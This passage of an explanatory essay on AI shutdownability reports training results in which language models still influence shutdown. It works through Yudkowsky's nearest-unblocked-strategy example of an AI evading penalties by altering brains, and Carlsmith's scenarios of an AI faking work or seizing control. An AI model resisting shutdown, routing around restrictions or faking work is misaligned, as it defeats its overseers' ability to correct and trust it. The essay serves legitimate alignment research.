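| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

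The first row is more relevant to safety than the second, which looks like a nearly complete success. After training, Qwen still gave something up to influence shutdown about three times in ten. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of doing this at each of ten independent opportunities would do it at least once 97 per cent of the time.

A forum post also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports another version of the results, covering four language models. DReST reduced the share of answers that influenced shutdown in all four, by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on a conventional reward. The reduction was 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain. These were small models answering prompts, whereas the shutdown tests on o3 and Grok 4 involved more capable models that could run commands on a computer.

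### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main objection to POST is that a longer life is often worth having. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 2 coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. It would still get a perfect usefulness score, because its result at each length is compared only with the best possible result for that length. Thorstad likens the agent to a tax dodger who decides he'll be richer for not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

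With two lengths and an even split, the agent can lose at most about half of what it could have collected. With ten lengths, only one of which offers many coins, it could lose about 90 per cent. The loss matters most when the agent has to protect itself to do its job. For example, people would want a planetary rover to shelter from a storm that would destroy it, even if sheltering used some of its power.

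Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and that the expected number of coins is a better measure of that. The loss of performance also shrinks if people decide when shutdown happens, since the agent then works as well as it can in whatever time they allow. Still, a large loss of performance is also a safety problem by Thornley's reasoning. He noted that developers might choose useful agents that don't accept shutdown if the only agents researchers can make that do accept it aren't useful.

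### Later training and other subgoals

Neutrality would also have to last through later training. In the coin game, a conventional reward favours the agent that extends its life, so further training on such rewards could restore a preference for late shutdown. Developers might have to apply the discount in every later stage. Thornley's doubts about training agents to dislike tampering also apply here, because an agent might learn to be neutral only in situations like those in its training. The tests with unfamiliar choices suggest that the training generalises to some extent. With DReST, though, developers only have to measure a trajectory's length and don't have to list every way of tampering with a button.

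POST doesn't remove the other convergent subgoals. Among trajectories of the same length, a fact-discovering agent still prefers those with more facts, so it has reasons to acquire computers and money and to keep its goal. Thornley acknowledges that he aims for less than Soares and colleagues, who also wanted agents to repair a broken shutdown button and to let people modify their goals. He says that if an agent's goals become outdated, people with a working button can shut it down and build a new one. Shutting down an agent that was gathering resources would also limit the harm, if people noticed in time.

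The shutdown button also has to keep working, and a neutral agent has little reason to maintain it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises this problem for a simple version of utility indifference. An indifferent agent won't sacrifice anything to avoid the button, but it might take the button apart if it found a slightly better use for the parts. A neutral agent might do the same if the parts would help it discover more facts however long it ran before shutdown.

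Helpers that an agent builds create a similar problem. If a trajectory ends when the original agent switches off, the agent could be neutral about its own shutdown while a helper carried on working. *Human Control* (2023) avoids this by formally defining a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too. To train for neutrality in that sense, developers would have to detect every helper an agent had built and measure how long each one ran.

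## Whether avoiding disaster still requires aligning the goal

AUP and Thornley's training for neutrality both leave most of the agent's goal as it is, and both have gaps that a capable agent might exploit. Such gaps may be impossible to close. The worst finding for this research would be that, for sufficiently capable agents, no incentive can both prevent catastrophe and keep the agent useful enough unless its goal is also aligned.

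### What the hypothesis claims

No theorem proves that avoiding disaster still requires aligning the goal. Thornley's theorems concern only the shutdown button, and he used them to look for a solution. The theorems on convergence describe what most goals favour, and Arbital points out that such claims don't rule out deliberately building an agent that avoids a convergent strategy. A proof would have to cover every possible incentive, including those nobody has thought of, while a single design that worked without an aligned goal would refute the hypothesis.

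The hypothesis has to include usefulness because safety is easy to achieve without it. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 from any plan and earns 0 by doing nothing. If its designers subtract 2 for every plan except doing nothing, all the other plans are worth −1 or less, so the agent never acts.

The hypothesis also depends on what "unaligned" means. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner judges a goal by whether the best policies for it do what people want. If a penalty worked so well that a paperclip maker made a modest number of paperclips and harmed nobody, the paperclip goal and the penalty together might count as an aligned goal under this definition. If so, no successful incentive could be a counterexample to the hypothesis. The hypothesis is only interesting if "the goal" means what the agent was pursuing before anyone added the incentive, and if the incentive isn't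 itself a description of everything people value.

The phrase "sufficiently capable" can also make the hypothesis untestable, since someone could dismiss any working design by saying that a smarter agent would defeat it. A fair test requires specifying in advance how capable the agent should be.

The hypothesis seems to have no single original source. Rohin Shah made a similar claim in 2018, in a forum discussion of an early version of AUP. He doubted that any measure of impact could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let an AI do useful things. He said he hadn't proved this and that his argument wasn't strong enough to convince everyone. Turner replied that it is hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it", and that several problems with impact measures had looked impossible until someone solved them. Victoria Krakovna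 largely agreed with Shah in a 2021 interview on AXRP.

Shah's claim is weaker than the hypothesis. It implies that a useful restriction must be based on some facts about what people value, which requires much less than giving the agent an aligned goal.

### Blocking one route leaves the next best

The case for the hypothesis starts with what an optimiser does when someone blocks its favourite plan. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to make people happy, where happiness is a property of their brains. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty, but the AI finds a similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover. With some invented scores, a shortened version runs as follows:

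| What the programmers have penalised | The AI's best plan | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Give people heroin | 100 |
| Giving people drugs itself | Pay others to give people heroin | 90 |
| Getting anyone else to give people drugs | Advertise heroin | 80 |
| Persuading people to take drugs | Take out the rubbish | 10 |
| The same, once the AI is more capable | Alter people's brains directly | 1,000 |

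In the fourth row, the programmers appear to have succeeded, but the AI behaves well only because it can't yet carry out the plan in the last row. In Yudkowsky's story, by the time it can, it can also stop them from editing its goal. The penalty may also be too small. If the programmers subtract 100 for each violation, the last plan would still be worth 900 even if the penalty covered it.

Plans similar to a banned one are likely to be dangerous too. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that an AI's attempt to do something is evidence that the behaviour scores highly by the AI's standards. Similar behaviour will often score nearly as well.

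Limits on effort can fail in the same way. One forum commenter imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips in a bin but finds every action slightly unpleasant, so it doesn't bother to build a fortress around the bin. It might still rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness, which would take little effort.

Arbital gives three conditions for the problem to recur: the AI is searching for whatever satisfies some criterion, the range of possible plans is too rich for people to check, and people have not fully specified what they value in that domain. In noughts and crosses, designers who want to ban the centre square can check that no other square works the same way. Chess has too many positions to check, but the program has an exact definition of which final positions count as wins, so nobody has to keep correcting its standard of good play.

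The problem becomes more serious as the agent finds more routes to disaster. Suppose a restriction has a 99 per cent chance of covering each route, independently of the others. The chance that it covers all of them is about 90 per cent for 10 routes, 37 per cent for 100, and less than 1 in 20,000 for 1,000. A restriction that works on a weak agent may therefore fail on a stronger one that can find more routes.

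But this calculation assumes that the routes are independent. If an agent applied a general concept, such as harming people against their will, one correct rule could cover a thousand routes. Yudkowsky replies that general concepts only look simple. "Poisonous" is one word, but a description that picked out every poisonous molecule would be enormously complicated. If an AI fully grasped what people mean by "low-value", its designers could tell it to pursue its task without doing anything low-value, and wouldn't need a list of penalties. But he thought a few instructions or a set of labelled examples were unlikely to teach it such a concept.

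Language models weaken this part of the argument, since they learn many human concepts from text without anyone defining them. A model that recognises forced drugging in all its forms doesn't need a separate rule for cocaine. But a model can recognise forced drugging without aiming to avoid it, and an agent that searches hard for high-scoring plans may find cases where its concept is wrong.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed". He saw this as a reason to avoid building systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal, and expected sensible researchers to work on other designs. Yudkowsky guessed that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a rich set of options. He expected Christiano to say that agents that do what an overseer would approve of don't maximise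 in this way, but bet that they would once someone worked out the details.

The argument also assumes that the agent still wants what the penalty forbids. An agent that is neutral about shutdown, for example, would have no reason to look for another way to delay it.

### The restriction has to be right too

Designers can avoid an endless list of banned acts by penalising something general, such as power. But then they have to define it, and a formula can miss what they meant, as AUP's does when an agent builds a helper. Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that this brings back the original problem, because people who can't write down what they want may not be able to write down what they want to prevent.

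Shah's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Suppose people had cared above all about being better than machines at games. AlphaGo would then have been a catastrophe, though it would have made the same moves on the same computers. A measure of impact that ignores human values has to treat the two cases alike, so it must either forbid AlphaGo in our world, where it is harmless, or allow it in a world where it is a disaster.

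This proves that no value-free measure is right for every set of values people might have had, but designers need a measure only for the values people do have. Turner considered the possibility that losing one game of Go to an AI might destroy all value in the universe and called it rather silly. If he is right that most catastrophes for humans would also ruin the prospects of agents with other goals, a measure could prevent most of those catastrophes while using little information about human values.

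Some cases seem to need more knowledge than that. In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan gave the example of an AI that deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city. He asked what, other than people caring about the city, makes this a side effect worth preventing when other changes to the weather are not. A measure of people's ability to get what they want would reflect the difference, but only if it included the people in the city and what they can do.

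The terms in which designers write a goal can also make alignment impossible. Turner thinks that if a reward must be a weighted sum of a webcam's pixel values, probably no choice of weights gives an aligned goal. A penalty written in the same terms would presumably fail too, because neither the reward nor the penalty refers to anything outside the webcam's image.

Even so, a restriction may be easier to specify than a complete goal, because it has to separate catastrophic plans from the rest but doesn't have to rank the rest correctly. Designers can also make the restriction cautious, so that most mistakes rule out harmless plans rather than allow disastrous ones, though this makes the agent less useful.

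### Whether a safe agent would still be useful

Yudkowsky concluded that an AI should work within conservative categories of permitted strategies, rather than search through everything that isn't banned. A strange new plan isn't permitted by default, so the AI can't get around the rules just by thinking of one. But people want advanced AI partly because it might think of new plans. A cancer treatment that nobody has imagined won't be on a list of approved treatments, though the permitted strategies could include proposing new treatments for people to test.

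Shah expected that making an agent safe would make it much less useful. He argued that if people wanted self-replicating space probes and couldn't build them without an AI's help, an AUP agent couldn't build them. Turner thought it could, but he hadn't yet published his reasons. Shah also suggested an easier standard, which was to rule out every scenario that ends in human extinction while allowing most of what people already used AI for. He doubted that an impact measure could meet even this standard if it had to work for any values, goals and environments.

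Which restrictions are acceptable depends on what people need the AI to do. Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that lack one or more of the traits that make agents dangerous. For example, such a system might have goals that extend only an hour ahead, or might not plan coherently towards outcomes in the world. It couldn't run a company for five years, but it might help researchers work out how to make a more capable system safe. A company competing to sell the most capable agent might find the same restrictions unacceptable.

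So each part of the case for aligning the goal needs an extra premise. The nearest unblocked strategy is a problem when an agent searches widely and still wants what people have forbidden. Specifying a restriction is as hard as specifying a whole goal only if avoiding catastrophe depends on most of what people value. And the loss of usefulness is a decisive objection to restrictions only if restricted systems can't do the work that matters. These premises may all be true of a superintelligent system, but nobody has established them.

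### Gaining power on people's behalf

Instrumental convergence might let an AI serve people without knowing all their values. Money, security and computing power help with most goals, so an AI could gather them for someone whose final goals it doesn't know. Christiano, whom Turner quotes, argued that catastrophes would mostly come from AI systems failing to pursue convergent subgoals effectively on people's behalf.

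Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, explained why this might be enough. She argued that people's eventual share of the universe's resources will roughly match their share of power when space settlement begins, unless something like a severe nuclear winter prevents anyone from settling space. People could therefore preserve the chance of a good future by keeping their share of power. Suppose people hold half of all resources and an unaligned AI holds the rest. If the AI triples its resources while people's own systems only double people's resources, people's share falls to 40 per cent, but it stays at 50 per cent if their systems also triple their resources.

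Taylor suggested estimating what kinds of power an unaligned system would try to acquire, then designing an AI that acquires the same kinds for its user. This is meant to keep the safe system competitive, whereas AUP makes an agent safer by restricting what it does.

The main objection is that a person may hold power in name without controlling how it is used. An AI could fill its user's bank account but decide how all the money is spent, or persuade the user to want whatever suits the AI. Turner considered a related design that doesn't require the AI to identify people. The AI would observe which of its own abilities grew most during an initial period, on the theory that people were already shaping the world to suit themselves, and then increase those abilities further. He expected a naive version to fail because it might pick a meaningless ability. In a fast-growing city, for instance,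 the ability to collect rubbish might grow faster than anything people care about.

Power is also partly competitive, as with Turner's Ogre and Giant. AI systems that gather power for different users could come into conflict, and other people could lose out.

This approach requires the AI to identify its user correctly and to want that user to have real control, including over the AI, but the AI doesn't need to know what the user ultimately values. Taylor expected that keeping the long-term balance of power in humanity's favour would be most of the alignment problem, and she didn't present the approach as a substitute for alignment.

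Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed in 2025 that an AI's objective should be human power. Their measure covers a wide variety of goals people might have, allows for people's limited rationality, and adds up power across people with a penalty for inequality and risk. The AI maximises this measure "softly", favouring better options without always choosing the best.

As a simplified example of the aversion to inequality, suppose an AI can leave three people able to achieve 90, 5 and 5 goals, or 30 goals each. The unequal result has the higher plain sum, 100 to 90. Adding the square roots instead gives the equal result the higher score, about 16.4 to 14.0, because extra power counts for less when a person already has a lot.

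People want to use their power, which often means giving some of it up. In Turner's candy example, suppose a person can also stay at the start for as long as they like. If they are very farsighted, their POWER is 4/5 at the start and 1/2 once they take the candy. An AI that crudely maximised their POWER would try to keep them from choosing anything. A better measure might avoid this, but its designers would have to decide how to weigh present options against later ones, whose power to count and which goals to include.

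Heitzig and Potham's proposal therefore replaces the agent's goal instead of restraining an agent with an unaligned goal. If it worked, it would suggest that a safe goal can be much simpler than a full account of human values, but it wouldn't show that an agent can be safe whatever its goal is.

### Goals that leave room for other goals

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, look for safety in how agents pursue subgoals. Suppose you care only about baking one chocolate cake. You don't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done, but you do mind if it melts while you're out buying cocoa powder, because you still need it. A subgoal comes with unstated limits, since pursuing it recklessly would spoil the rest of the plan.

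A chef working in a restaurant faces broader limits. He wants the restaurant to succeed but doesn't know what the next customers will order, so he avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that might be useful for any dish. He also works with other chefs, so he puts the eggs where they will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with nearly every task, so a chef who bakes a cake to help the restaurant keeps them available to everyone, while a chef whose only final goal was the cake might take them all.

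Wentworth and Lorell then propose dropping the final goal, so that an AI might treat all its goals as subgoals and avoid interfering with things that help most other agents achieve their own goals. They think such an AI would also act predictably and make it easy for people to find out what it was doing.

One commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they want the same restaurant to succeed, and saw no reason for an agent to respect people who want something else. He predicted that an agent with only convergent subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth replied that the agent's limits would prevent this if it interfered with subgoals that serve many different final goals. The agent might build batteries on a large scale, but would leave other agents' plans intact and make the batteries easy for them to use.

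That reply explains how the agent should behave, but not what would motivate it to behave that way. The chef protects the counter space because he cares about the restaurant. If an agent lacks that final goal, its designers need some other way to make it care about other agents' plans. They also need to decide which plans deserve protection, since money and computers help criminals too.

The limits may be hard to set. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation stops every other chef from working for a while, though closing may be the best thing for the restaurant. The commenter who raised the point about batteries thought fixed limits would usually be either easy to get around or so strict that they paralysed the agent. He preferred an agent that stops and asks someone when its plans look unusually hard to reverse. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that the agent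 could treat resources as if they had prices and owners, so that it could use them without ignoring the effect on others. Wentworth liked this version, but it too depends on finding a way to divide up the world that suits many different goals.

Wentworth and Lorell presented this as a research idea and hadn't formally defined the limits. They suggested training a system to work alongside many copies of itself on shared tasks to see what happens. Their agent wouldn't need to know people's final values, but it would need a reliable motive to protect people's ability to pursue them.

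### Between full trust and full control

Carlsmith also asks for less than a correct goal. He thinks alignment researchers concentrate too much on two extremes: an AI with motives so good that people could trust it with any amount of power, and safeguards that would hold even if an AI's motives were as bad as possible. These extremes are easier to analyse, and reaching either would be more comforting. But nobody requires other people to be trustworthy with unlimited power, and few would be.

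In between, imperfect motives and imperfect safeguards can work together. In the earlier comparison, successful control is worth 100 to an AI, failure is worth 0, and its scruples lower the value of trying by 10. To keep the AI from trying, cooperation has to be worth more than 40 if the chance of success is 50 per cent, more than 80 if it is 90 per cent and more than 89 if it is 99 per cent. As safeguards weaken, preventing an attempt depends more on the AI's motives.

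Carlsmith adds that a useful AI must also prefer doing its work properly to any other option that doesn't involve seeking power. Suppose an AI values doing its work properly at 60, faking it at 65 and trying to seize control at 40. It won't try to seize control, but it will fake the work. People might get it to prefer proper work by checking the work more carefully.

The main objection is that this balance may not last once takeover becomes easy. Carlsmith accepts that superintelligent systems might create new imbalances of power, but he doesn't think this justifies abandoning ordinary methods. He is also interested in weaker systems. A mixture of motives and safeguards is more likely to work for them, and they might help people prepare for stronger ones.

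### All of the goal or part of the motives

These proposals disagree about which motive the AI needs, but none of them would be safe with arbitrary motives and unlimited ability. It might seem to follow that disaster is avoidable only if people align the whole goal. But that confuses two claims:

- The whole goal must be aligned, so that pursuing it fully gives people what they want.
- Some part of the agent's motives must be right, so that it doesn't choose a catastrophe.

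An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would choose the one it ranks highest, and nobody could stop it. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, of which 95 are catastrophic, four are tolerable and one is what people most want. To avoid disaster, the agent must rank one of the five acceptable outcomes highest. That outcome doesn't have to be the best of the five, and the agent can rank the other 99 in any order. So even with the most capable agent possible, avoiding disaster requires getting part of its goal right, but not necessarily all of it.

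Below that limit, an agent with bad motives may still not do much harm, because it can't succeed or expects to lose too much by trying. Arguments about an all-powerful agent therefore don't necessarily apply to the first systems that people find hard to control.

The practical difference between the two claims depends on how hard it is to get an acceptable outcome without aiming for the best one. Turner suspected that very few objectives would avoid catastrophe when an AI maximised them. Aiming for a tolerable result would save designers little effort if nearly all of those few were fully aligned, but it could save a great deal if they include simple goals such as preserving people's control.

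A motive that is right in itself can also lose out to other motives. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, told Robert Wiblin that this is the problem with training an AI both to pursue a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and to be corrigible, meaning careful, open about its mistakes and obedient to the people in charge. The useful goal creates subgoals that work against correction. Harms would therefore make corrigibility the AI's only goal, so that it has no other goal to protect. Its designers wouldn't have to describe everything people value, but they would have to get all of this narrower goal right, and the people in charge would still have to give good instructions.
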